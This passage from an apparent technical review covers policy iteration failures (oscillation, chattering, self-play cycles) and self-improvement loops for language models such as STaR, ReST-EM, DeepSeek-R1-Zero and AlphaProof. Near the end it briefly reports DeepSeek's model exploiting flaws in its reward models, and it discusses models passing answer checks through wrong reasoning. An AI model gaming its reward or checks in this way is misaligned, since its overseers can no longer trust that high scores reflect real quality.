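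The Q-values estimate the return if the agent changes one action and then goes back to its old policy, so they may be wrong for an agent that follows the new policy on every move. If the agent follows the new policy with only a small probability α on each move, it nearly always goes back to the old one after a change, and the Q-values remain good predictions. The gain from mixing grows in proportion to α, while the possible harm from several changes interacting grows with α², so a small enough step is safe if the measured advantage is positive.

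The steps can be very small. With γ = 0.9, a maximum value of 10 and a measured advantage of 0.5, Scherrer's formula gives an α of about 0.0014. In the table, ε = 0.01 is the average amount by which the trained policy's actions fall short of the best ones.

| | Direct | Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Improves in every round | not guaranteed | yes, on average over the starting states |
| Bound on the loss | about C · ε / (1 − γ)² | 2C\* · ε / (1 − γ)² |
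| Rounds needed | 70 | up to 65 million |

As ε shrinks, the number of rounds grows like log(1/ε) for the direct method and like 1/ε² for the conservative one. The figure of 65 million rounds comes from dividing the most there is to gain, 10 points, by the guaranteed gain per round, about 0.00000015 points.

The conservative method's guarantee is better but still weak. In the 1,000-state example, the bound on loss is about 1,000 for the direct method and 100 for the conservative one, and both exceed 10, the most any policy can lose. Even perfect coverage lowers the conservative bound only to 2.

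Scherrer reports that a fixed step such as α = 0.1 works well in practice, though he proves only a weaker guarantee for it. In the example, this step needs about 690 rounds. He also proposes keeping the policies from all rounds and playing the newest one on the first move, the one before it on the second, and so on. This method has a guarantee like the conservative method's and the speed of the direct one, but it requires storing every policy.

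### Oscillation and chattering

When errors prevent the loop from settling, it can cycle through the same policies repeatedly. Bertsekas shows this with a two-state example. In a simplified version, an agent in state 1 can stay there and earn 1 point, or go to state 2 and earn nothing. From state 2 it always returns to state 1, again earning nothing. With γ = 0.9, staying forever is worth 10 and always leaving is worth 0.

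The program stores a single number, r, and uses r as the value of state 1 and 2r as the value of state 2. It fits r to the states its current policy visits.

| Current policy | r | Estimated value of staying | Estimated value of leaving | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | Leave |
| Leave | 0 | 1 | 0 | Stay |

The program switches policies in every round. While the agent stays in state 1, the estimate for that state is exact, but the estimate for state 2 is 20 instead of 9. Weighting both states equally doesn't help here, because the best fit is then r = 5.6 and leaving still has a higher estimated value than staying, 10.1 against 6.0.

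If staying loses 1 point instead of earning 1, the program gets stuck. An agent that starts by staying has r = −10, so staying looks worth −10 and leaving −18. It keeps losing a point per step, although it would lose nothing by leaving.

*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes a less obvious form of oscillation called chattering, in which the parameters converge but the policy keeps switching. Suppose the program in the original example changes r a little at a time. When r is below 1.11, staying looks better, and the agent's experience then pushes r up towards 10. When r is above 1.11, leaving looks better and r falls towards 0. So r settles near 1.11, and training appears to have converged to someone watching only r, even though the agent keeps switching between staying and leaving.

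*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that the same mechanism can also lead to the worst available policy. In the paper's task, an agent chooses once between a left path through states B and D and a right path through states C and E. The left path and B are both worth 0, while the right path and C are both worth 2. The program uses one number to estimate the values of both B and E, and another for both C and D. The three versions of the task differ only in when the rewards arrive, which changes the values of D and E.

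| True values of D and E | Estimates after going left (left, right) | Estimates after going right (left, right) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | switches every round |
| −1 and −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | keeps its starting path |
| −1 and 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | always ends up going left |

In all three versions, the estimates are perfect for every state on the path the agent takes, so the training error is zero. The estimates are wrong only on the path it doesn't take, but the greedy step has to compare both paths. Young and Sutton found similar behaviour with neural networks.

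Sometimes better coverage of rarely visited states stops the oscillation. *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) gives an example with four states in a row, in which the agent can go left or right. An agent that always goes right spends 89% of its time in the last state and only 0.1% in the first. A fit weighted by these visits is so inaccurate in the rarely visited states that the next policy always goes left, and the one after that always goes right. With equal weight on all four states, the loop reaches the optimal policy in two rounds.

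Bertsekas proves that the loop settles if it groups similar states and evaluates each group with fixed weights. Young and Sutton's program also groups states, but its weights change with the policy, so the proof doesn't apply. The loop can also settle on a bad policy, as it does for the agent that keeps accepting a penalty to stay where it is.

Bertsekas's main evidence that oscillation causes trouble in real programs comes from Tetris. Programs that used policy iteration with a standard set of 22 board features averaged a few thousand points. A random search over the weights of the same features reached averages of 600,000 to 900,000, so the features were not the cause of the low scores. Bertsekas blames oscillation between poor policies. But this explanation is uncertain, because a policy gradient method and a linear programming method, which work differently, also scored only a few thousand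 with these features. In his 2018 survey, he reports that another variant of approximate policy iteration later played Tetris far better than earlier ones.

Large neural networks may be less prone to oscillation because they can represent values more accurately. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) studies how often the actions that such networks rank highest change during training. It argues that oscillation is probably not the cause, since the networks should be able to fit any value function reasonably well, and many of the changes don't affect performance. A changing policy therefore doesn't by itself show that the loop has failed.

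### A guarantee for the teacher and student together

Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, analyse a loop with a fast student and a slow teacher that plans ahead, and they present the Hex program and AlphaGo Zero as examples of this approach. In their method, the teacher has to stay close to the student, and the student may change only a little in each round. Their main theorem bounds the student's gain in one round:

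gain ≥ L + A/(1 − γ) − βm/(1 − γ)².

- L is the teacher's lead over the old student.
- A is the new student's average advantage over the teacher, in states that the old student visits.
- β limits how far the student's probabilities may move.
- m is the size of the largest average advantage or disadvantage of the new student's actions in any state.

Suppose γ = 0.9, L = 0.5, A = 0.01 and m = 0.1. With β = 0.02, the theorem guarantees a gain of 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.4. With β = 0.1, the last term grows to 1, and the round may lose up to 0.4. A better teacher raises L, but the student may still move too far.

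The theorem assumes that the student can do at least as well as the teacher in the states the old student visits. If the student's network can't represent the teacher's choices, A can become negative and cancel the gain.

Sun and colleagues' student learns to prefer actions that are good by the teacher's values rather than simply copying the teacher, so it can improve on the teacher's own choices. If the teacher stops planning ahead, L is zero and the method reduces to conservative policy iteration, which can still make progress, whereas a student that only copies would have nothing new to learn.

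When L and A become small, the loop has stalled, but the policy may still be poor. Sun and colleagues prove that the policy is near-optimal only if the student can choose the best action in every state and training starts from states much like those an optimal policy visits. Suppose L and A have fallen to 0.001, β = 0.1, and an optimal policy visits some states ten times as often as training starts in them. The bound on the teacher's remaining loss is then 11 points, which is uninformative because the loss cannot exceed 10.

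Sun and colleagues compared their method with conservative policy iteration on ten randomly generated problems with 1,000 states each. Their method needed fewer episodes, though each round took longer. It also needed fewer episodes than a standard policy gradient method on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and flying a helicopter. None of these experiments used a tree search.

### How deep a search has to look

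Lookahead makes the loop more stable because the search replaces some estimates with real rewards. In the version of Young and Sutton's task that switches every round, a two-move search stops the switching, but an agent that starts on the left path stays there. In the version that always ends up going left, a two-move search doesn't help. A three-move search reaches the end of both paths, so it uses no estimates and the agent goes right in every version.

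Winnicki and Srikant (2023), in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*, study games in which two players move at the same time and one player's gain is the other's loss. In the simplest form of policy iteration, both players compute their best strategies from the current values, and the next values come from playing these strategies against each other. This method can fail to converge because the policy improvement theorem relies on an agent that only ever raises its values, whereas here one player tries to raise them and the other to lower them.

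An older algorithm avoids the problem by calculating the opponent's best response in every round. This is expensive, much like training a new adversary against a Go program each time. Winnicki and Srikant instead have both players look H steps ahead before choosing their strategies. They prove that the values converge to those of optimal play if

γ^(H−1) + 2(1 + γ^m) · γ^(H−1) / (1 − γ) < 1,

where m is the number of steps for which the algorithm then plays out the strategies to update the values. If m is very large, the condition requires a depth of 4 for γ = 0.5, 30 for γ = 0.9 and 529 for γ = 0.99. At γ = 0.9, a depth of 30 guarantees only that each round reduces the error by about 6%, while a depth of 50 reduces it by about 89%.

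These depths are sufficient but may not be necessary. The proof also assumes a search that considers every action at every step, which is impossible in Go to a depth of 30. AlphaZero's tree search examines only a small part of the possible continuations, so the theorem doesn't show that AlphaZero must converge.

### Going in circles against oneself

Self-play can cycle even if every value is exact. Suppose a program learns rock–paper–scissors by always finding the best response to its latest version. If it starts with rock, the next three versions play paper, scissors and then rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before, so a rating based only on these matches would rise forever, even though the program returns to the same strategy every three versions.

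The program does better if it responds to all its past versions together. In the table, a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. When two responses are equally good, the program picks the one it didn't play last.

| Rounds so far | Past moves (rock, paper, scissors) | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | paper |
| 3 | 1, 2, 0 | scissors |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | rock |
| 9 | 4, 2, 3 | paper |
| 10 | 4, 3, 3 | paper |

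After ten rounds, the average of the program's moves is 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors. An opponent who knows this can gain only 0.1 points per game, compared with 1 point against any single version. Over more rounds, the average approaches one third each, which nobody can exploit. The newest version is still easy to beat, so the program should play the average of all its versions.

Go has an optimal strategy that never needs to randomise, but imperfect Go programs can still form cycles. The adversary in the previous section beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would beat easily.

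### Which safeguard helps with which failure

A KL limit keeps each new policy close to the old one, because Q-values and training data describe the old policy and become less reliable as the new one moves away. It doesn't correct the values themselves. In the version of Young and Sutton's task that always leads left, a mixture of both paths also makes left look better, so small steps only delay the bad policy. In the version that switches every round, small steps settle near an equal mixture of the two paths, which earns 1 point instead of 2.

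Replay buffers, which keep training data from earlier rounds, reduce sudden changes and preserve examples of states the latest policy no longer visits. AlphaGo Zero's buffer held 20 batches of 25,000 games. If each batch came from a new network, the student learned roughly an average of 20 teachers. This resembles a conservative step and, in a game with cycles, responding to past opponents.

The Hex version that kept most of its older data was stronger, but it also updated its teacher more often, so the older data may not be the reason.

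Testing a new network before using it as the teacher protects against rounds that make the policy worse. In Young and Sutton's task, a program that compared the actual rewards of both paths would never switch from right to left. If it started on the left, though, it could still get stuck there, because the test can't produce a better proposal.

The choice of opponents matters too. In rock–paper–scissors, each new version would beat the previous one even as the program cycled through the same three moves. Testing against a collection of older versions would reveal the cycle. Any such test needs a score that the program can't influence, such as the result of a game, and a program that judges its own answers may not have one.

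## Imitating answers that pass a check

A language model doing mathematics has no opponent and usually no search tree, but for many problems in mathematics and programming, a simple program can check whether an answer is right. The program compares the model's final number with the known one or runs the model's code against a set of tests. This check is external because its result doesn't depend on the model's own assessment of the answer.

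With such a check, the loop needs no search. The teacher is the model plus several attempts and a filter.

1. The model writes several answers to each training problem.
2. The check accepts or rejects each answer.
3. The model trains to reproduce the accepted answers, including the reasoning in them.
4. The updated model writes the next answers, and the procedure repeats.

### The filter as an improvement operator

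Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model writes answer y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the check accepts the answer and 0 if not. The model's success rate on the problem, p(x), is the total probability of all accepted answers. The filter produces answers with probabilities

t(y|x) = π(y|x) · r(x, y) / p(x).

Suppose a model writes two wrong answers with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3, and two right ones with probabilities 0.15 and 0.05, so its success rate is 0.2. The filter removes the wrong answers and divides the probabilities of the right ones by 0.2. The resulting teacher is always right, and it gives the two right answers with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as before. This is Ghosh and colleagues' operator from the section on distillation, with the result of the check as the Q-value.

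The teacher needs 1/p attempts for each accepted answer on average, here five. The student has to learn to succeed in one. How much of the gain does it keep? Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, answer this with expectation–maximisation, a statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the hidden part is what a correct solution looks like. For any student π′ with success rate p′,

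log p′(x) ≥ −KL(t‖π′),

and for the old policy the two sides are equal. The expectation step builds the teacher t, and the maximisation step trains the student to bring KL(t‖π′) down. As with Ghosh and colleagues' operator in general, a student that is closer to the teacher than the old policy was therefore has a higher success rate. In the example, the divergence starts at log 5, or 1.61. If training reduces it to 0.5, the student's success rate is at least 61%.

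The guarantee applies only to problems in the training set, and to each one separately. In practice, the student learns from a sample of the teacher's answers rather than from the exact probabilities.

### Learning from failures as well

Filtered imitation is closely related to policy gradient learning, which changes a network's parameters in whatever direction raises the average reward fastest. With a reward of 0 or 1, that direction is

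average of r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

over the model's own answers, where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the parameters that makes answer y more likely. Rejected answers have r = 0 and drop out. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, point out that their filter does the same thing. The first small step of filtered imitation therefore goes in the policy gradient's direction. After that the two methods diverge, because filtered imitation keeps training on the old policy's answers, whereas standard policy gradient methods keep drawing new ones from the latest policy.

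Failures become useful if the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the reward. Over infinitely many answers the subtraction makes no difference, since making some answers more likely always makes others less likely. With a handful of answers it makes the estimate less noisy, and it lowers the probability of the particular mistakes the model made. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, draws 16 answers to each question and gives each one the weight

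(reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards.

| Right answers out of 16 | Weight of each right answer | Weight of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

Filtered imitation would give every right answer a weight of 1 and every wrong answer a weight of 0. The group method gives more weight to rare successes and rare failures. But if all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from them with the group method either, because they all have the same reward.

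### How far sampling can reach

A model that solves a problem with probability p finds at least one right answer in k independent attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate per attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 56% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter can only select from answers the model already writes. The softened operator has a similar limit because it cannot raise a probability of zero, and so does a tree search that never visits a move with a tiny prior.

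Progress on harder problems has to come from generalisation between problems. If a training set contains 1,000 problems that the model solves 0.1% of the time, 16 attempts at each will solve about 16 of them. If training on those answers, and on the many correct answers to easier problems, raises the success rate on the other hard problems to 1%, the next round will solve about 15% of them. If the success rate on those problems stays at 0.1%, the next round will do no better than the first.

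Zelikman and colleagues saw such a progression when they taught a model to add. At first the model got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones. In the plain version of their loop, it generally stayed poor at sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly turns 13/32 into 1/2. A check that looks only at the final answer accepts the first calculation even though the method is invalid. This is called a false positive, and a model that trains on it learns to cross out digits.

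False positives are more common when it is easier to be right by luck. Suppose a model reasons soundly, and so always answers correctly, on some share of its attempts and guesses on the rest. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are guesses.

| Chance that a guess is right | Sound reasoning in 50% of attempts | Sound reasoning in 5% of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (yes or no) | 33% | 90% |
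| 1 in 5 (multiple choice) | 17% | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 (a three-digit number) | 0.1% | 2% |

False positives make up the largest share of passing answers on hard problems, where a new right answer would also be most valuable. Taking more samples doesn't change that share for a given problem, but it lets more of the hardest problems enter the training set through a lucky guess.

Zelikman and colleagues found many false positives in multiple-choice questions about everyday life. Typically, the model wrote that the answer must have a certain property and chose an option that it claimed had it, but didn't explain why that option had the property. Drawing more varied samples consistently led to worse models, and when the task was addition, the written working turned into nonsense. Singh and colleagues got good results with equally random sampling, but they used Google's much stronger PaLM 2 models,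 so it is unclear when extra variety becomes harmful.

### STaR and the answer as a hint

STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner) was an early version of this loop for language models. Zelikman and colleagues started with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and a large set of questions with answers but no worked solutions. They put a few worked examples in the prompt, ten for the everyday questions, to show the model how to write out its reasoning, or rationale, before the answer.

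STaR takes only one answer per question, close to the model's most likely one, so questions that the model usually gets wrong contribute nothing. Zelikman and colleagues therefore give the model the correct answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it, a step they call rationalization.

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for every question.
2. For each question it got wrong, it tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
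3. The program keeps every rationale that ends in the correct answer, and deletes the hints from the prompts.
4. Training starts again from the original GPT-J, using all the rationales from this round.
5. The newly trained model returns to step 1, until its accuracy stops rising.

Deleting the hint makes this distillation, because the teacher saw the answer when it wrote the rationale and the student has to produce the same rationale from the question alone. The hint also weakens the check, because a model that already has the answer can repeat it after any argument. In preliminary experiments, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization substantially increased false positives, and they left it out of their method.

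The hints clearly helped with addition. After one round with them, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32%, and the model learned sums of several lengths at once instead of one length after another. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums with one to five digits right. A GPT-J model trained on 10,000 sums without worked steps reached 76.3%.

The other two tests were CommonsenseQA, which consists of multiple-choice questions with five options, and GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren.

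| Version of GPT-J | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on the answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR almost matched the 73.0% accuracy of a version of GPT-3 that was 30 times as large and had trained on the answers alone. Zelikman and colleagues ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best result, which somewhat overstates STaR's accuracy.

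The loop stalled on GSM8K. After 36 rounds, the version without hints was training on only a quarter of the problems, because it had no correct solutions to the rest. Ten further rounds with hints raised this to 28.7%, with only 0.5% of the problems added through rationalization. Guessing a number is much harder than guessing among five options, and knowing the final number evidently did little to help GPT-J find the steps. GPT-2, an even smaller model, could not get the loop started on addition.

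Zelikman and colleagues tested whether the reasoning improved along with the answers. They asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the rationale written after training higher. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because they judged how well a rationale seemed to justify the answer, and a convincing argument can still be wrong.

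Training on successes can change a model's calibration, the match between its confidence and how often it is right, as well as its accuracy. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as a baseline and describes it as often worsening calibration. One plausible reason is that the training data contain no failures, so the model has no examples of when to be unsure.

### More samples and more rounds

Singh and colleagues named their version ReST-EM, after expectation–maximisation and an earlier method, ReST. They tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on the introductory problems of APPS, a set of programming tasks. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, checked against the known answer, and 64 to each programming problem, checked with a set of tests.

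They kept at most 10 correct solutions per problem. Without the limit, a MATH problem that the model solves 90% of the time would supply about 29 solutions, and one that it solves 10% of the time would supply about 3. Training would then concentrate on problems the model can already solve. With the limit, the two problems supply about 10 and 3 solutions.

Accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points on MATH and by between 5.6 and 6.4 on APPS, depending on the model. Most of the gain came in the first round. On MATH, the larger model reached 41.0% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, accuracy fell in the second round.

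Accuracy on the training problems kept rising in every round, but the model didn't learn much that applied to new ones. Singh and colleagues suspect that it overfitted, especially on APPS, which had only 2,342 training problems compared with 7,500 for MATH. STaR stalled for a different reason, because its model ran out of problems it could solve.

Repeating the loop still helped somewhat. When Singh and colleagues instead drew three times as many solutions from the original model and trained once, the resulting model scored 40.3% on MATH, below the models from both the second and third rounds. An improved model apparently writes solutions that the original rarely or never finds, or at least better ones to learn from, although the differences are small and come from single runs.

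Singh and colleagues also trained two copies of the model on about 5,000 MATH problems, one using a single human-written solution to each problem and the other using a single correct solution written by the model. The second copy did better. They suggest that the model's own solutions are easier for it to learn because they are closer to what it would naturally write. If so, the human solutions may have been less useful for training even if they were better mathematics.

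Performance improved most on problems that the original model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. It also improved on problems the model solved less than 25% of the time, but by less, which is consistent with the arithmetic of sampling.

Like STaR, ReST-EM starts each round's training from the original model so that small errors and habits do not accumulate. Continuing from the previous round's model worked about as well on APPS but much worse on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

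### When the filter removes wrong steps

False positives enter the training data in every round, so the reasoning may not improve. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL-STaR* that it does improve under certain conditions.

Their simplest case is a problem with two steps and two options at each step. Two wrong steps also lead to the right answer. Suppose the model picks the right option 60% of the time at each step. It takes two right steps with probability 0.36 and two wrong ones with probability 0.16. The check accepts both, so 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of the accepted solutions have two right steps. If training reproduces the accepted solutions exactly, the model's accuracy at each step rises to 69%.

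| Rounds | Accuracy at each step | Right answers | Accepted solutions with wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 52% | 31% |
| 1 | 69% | 57% | 16% |
| 2 | 84% | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 96% | 93% | 0.2% |

Wrong steps disappear even though the filter checks only the answers, because right steps lead to the right answer more often. This depends on the model's starting accuracy at each step. At exactly 50%, the model takes two right steps as often as two wrong ones, so filtering changes nothing. At 40%, which is below the range the theorem covers, accuracy at each step falls to 31%, 16% and 4% over three rounds. The share of right answers still rises exactly as in the table, so the answers alone don't show whether the steps are getting better or worse.

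Chang and colleagues prove that, for any number of steps and options, the loop converges to correct reasoning if the model does better than chance at every step, or if it is at chance in exactly one step and better than chance at all the others. In the second case, the first round improves only the step that was at chance, and from then on all the steps improve.

If two steps are pure guesses, the loop makes no progress. A right answer gives no information about either guess on its own, because the second guess can always compensate for the first.

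A model can do better than chance and still get most of its right answers from solutions with at least one wrong step. In one of the paper's test settings, each solution has three steps with 64 options each, and the model picks the right option about 11% of the time. By the paper's formula, only 9% of its initial right answers come from three right steps. The theorem still guarantees convergence, but it assumes enough samples to reproduce all the probabilities exactly, and here fewer than 2% of attempts succeed.

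The proof also assumes that each step depends only on the one before it, that every solution has the same number of steps, and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. Real models don't meet these assumptions. Their errors are often systematic, and a common mistake may lead to the right answer more reliably than a difficult correct step.

Chang and colleagues tested the predictions on small language models with artificial tasks such as converting numbers to binary. They first trained the models on deliberately noisy solutions to set the accuracy of each step. The results roughly followed the theory, and wrong steps became rarer in the training data. The models learned somewhat faster than predicted because they exaggerated the most frequent patterns in the data. When two steps were set to chance accuracy, the models still improved at the other steps, which the theory does not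 predict. However, they fell well short of a near-perfect score.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason without training on any worked solutions after pretraining, not even its own. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network trained only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning directly, using the group weights described above.

1. The program picks 32 questions, and the model writes 16 answers to each.
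2. Rules score each answer. One reward is for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the prescribed markers.
3. The program compares each answer's score with the other 15 and computes its weight.
4. Training makes answers with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. A limit on each update and a small KL penalty keep the policy from moving too far at once.

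The penalty measures how far the policy is from a reference copy of the model. Every 400 steps the program replaces this copy with the latest version, so the policy can move far from its starting point over the run. After 10,400 steps, the model had generated about 5.3 million answers.

Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote over several answers, it reached 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer, and the model checked and revised its own work more often, although it was not directly rewarded for this. Accuracy jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to 65,536 tokens.

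DeepSeek deliberately left out imitation because it believed that human solutions would limit what the model could discover and often omit steps such as checking. As with AlphaGo Zero, the result shows that a model can do very well without human examples. It does not show that human examples would have made the model worse, because DeepSeek did not compare it with an otherwise identical model trained first on worked solutions.

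DeepSeek returned to imitation for the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It collected R1-Zero's answers to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and another model rewrite them in a more natural style. DeepSeek then trained a fresh copy of the base model on these answers. This copy scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, and DeepSeek attributes the gap to the small number of examples. Further rounds of reinforcement learning and filtered imitation raised the score to 79.8%. Most of the model's skill at mathematics came from reinforcement learning, while imitation mainly made it easier to use.

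Like a filter, a reward for the final answer cannot distinguish sound reasoning from a lucky guess. R1-Zero's roughly 80,000 reasoning questions included 22,000 science questions with four to eight options, where a guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily judge whether a proof in ordinary language is correct.

### AlphaProof and formal proofs

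A program can check a proof written in a formal language. In Lean, the best known, every step has to follow from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean would reject the pupil's crossing out of digits even where it gives the right fraction. Checking proofs this way avoids the main weakness of checking only final answers, which is that wrong reasoning passes when it gives the right result.

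Google DeepMind built AlphaProof around this check. The system treats a proof as a one-player game. A position is the list of statements left to prove, and a move is a tactic, such as simplifying an equation or starting a proof by induction. Lean carries out each tactic, rejects those that don't apply, and returns the new position. The player wins when no statements remain.

According to *AlphaProof Paper*, a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, the search resembles AlphaZero's tree search with one addition for proofs that split into parts. A proof by induction, for example, must show that the statement holds for the first number and that it carries over from each number to the next. Because the proof needs both parts, the search passes back the value of the hardest one, much as if an opponent always chose which part had to be proved. If the two parts have estimated values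 of 0.9 and 0.3, the induction tactic gets 0.3. Where the program has a free choice between tactics, it can look for the best one.

The training loop has the same form as the one for board games.

1. A language model translates mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean.
2. The search tries to prove or disprove each statement.
3. Lean checks every step, so only valid proofs count as successes.
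4. The network trains on what the search found, and the improved network guides the next search.

The summary *AlphaProof & Alpha Geometry 2* names Google's Gemini as the model that did the translation. AlphaProof's training set contained 80 million translated statements (Nature Asia, 2025). A collection that large is bound to contain mistranslations, some of them false. This is one reason to search for disproofs too, because a disproof of a false statement is valid mathematics and just as good for training. Translation errors matter more when people want the solution to a particular problem, because Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement but not that the statement says what its author meant.

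Some problems remain unsolved after this training. Particle.news' *Nature Publishes AlphaProof, DeepMind's Verifiable Math AI Behind IMO Silver-Level Score* describes how AlphaProof continues to learn while working on them. It generates many variants of each problem and runs reinforcement learning on those variants. For example, a variant might restrict a claim about all whole numbers to the even ones.

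This should help because a program with almost no chance of proving the original statement has almost nothing to learn from more attempts at it. Some of the variants will be easier, so the search can prove them, and training on those proofs may raise the chance of proving the original. The program moves from easy to hard problems as it does in training, but here the exercises are made for a single problem.

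In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for secondary school students (*Breakthrough models AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solve advanced reasoning problems in mathematics*, 2024). AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof solved the other three. Their combined score matched that of a silver medallist. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the researchers as calling this the first medal-level performance by an AI system.

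The result took several days of computation, while the students have nine hours over two days. The extra time doesn't make the proofs less valid, but it makes the medal a poor comparison of ability. Olympiad problems are also short to state and known to have a solution. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that AlphaProof has limitations with other kinds of difficult problems.

### What people supplied to each system

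*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision. The definition explicitly allows separate checkers, reward models and teachers. All the systems in this section fit this definition, and all relied on people in several ways.

| | STaR | ReST-EM | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | a few worked examples in the prompt | a few worked examples in the prompt | none after pretraining |
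| Rules or simulator | none | running the code | running the code |
| Check | comparison with the answer | comparison with the answer, program tests | comparison with the answer, program tests, format rule |
| Reference answers | for every question | for mathematics | for mathematics, science and some logic puzzles |
| Pretraining on text | GPT-J | PaLM 2 | DeepSeek-V3-Base |

Pretraining is the largest of these inputs. DeepSeek acknowledges that its base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including many examples of step-by-step reasoning, and says this is why the model could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in the training data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so part of R1-Zero's initial ability may have come from those answers.

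AlphaProof depends less on reference answers, since Lean can check a proof without comparing it to another one. Lean's rules serve as both the simulator and the check, and the translation step relies on a model pretrained on human text. AlphaProof is not clear evidence that a system can do without demonstrations, because it may have imitated human proofs before learning to find its own by reinforcement learning.

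People also supplied the problems, which are not among the five kinds of input. AlphaProof made its formal statements by translating problems from ordinary language, although Science Media Centre Spain describes its training problems as self-formulated. ReST-EM stopped improving sooner on the smaller of its two problem sets. A fixed list of problems runs out, unlike the new positions that self-play in Go can produce indefinitely.

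For writing and general conversation, no rule can decide whether an answer is correct, so DeepSeek trained reward models to score R1's answers. It used the helpfulness and safety scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because longer training led the model to exploit flaws in the scoring instead of writing better answers.

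## The same model as teacher, given extra information

A failed attempt often comes with more information than a reward of zero. A program that crashes prints an error message, and many exercises have a worked solution. GRPO, the group method that DeepSeek used to train R1-Zero, uses only the rewards, so the model learns nothing from a question when every answer in the group fails. On-policy self-distillation adds the error message or the solution to the model's own prompt. With this hint, the same network often predicts better next steps, so it can teach a copy of itself that is given only the question. Researchers call the hint privileged information because the student doesn't receive it.

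### One model in two roles

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses worked solutions to mathematics problems as hints. The method is on-policy distillation, but the teacher has a hint instead of being a larger model. The student sees only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher, a copy of the same model, gets the problem, the solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. It gives probabilities for the next token at every point of the student's answer, without writing anything itself, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

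Let x be the problem, c the hint, and y the student's answer, with N tokens. The loss for this answer is

(1/N) Σ KL( π_T(·|x, c, y_before n) ‖ π(·|x, y_before n) ),

where the sum runs over the positions n, and y_before n is the text the student had written by then. The teacher π_T stays fixed during the update. If training could change it too, the loss would also fall if the teacher learned to ignore the hint.

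Zhao and colleagues freeze the teacher at the start of training, so a better student never produces a better teacher, and the method amounts to a single round of expert iteration. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) and *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher improves with the student because it slowly follows it, for instance as a moving average of the student's parameters.

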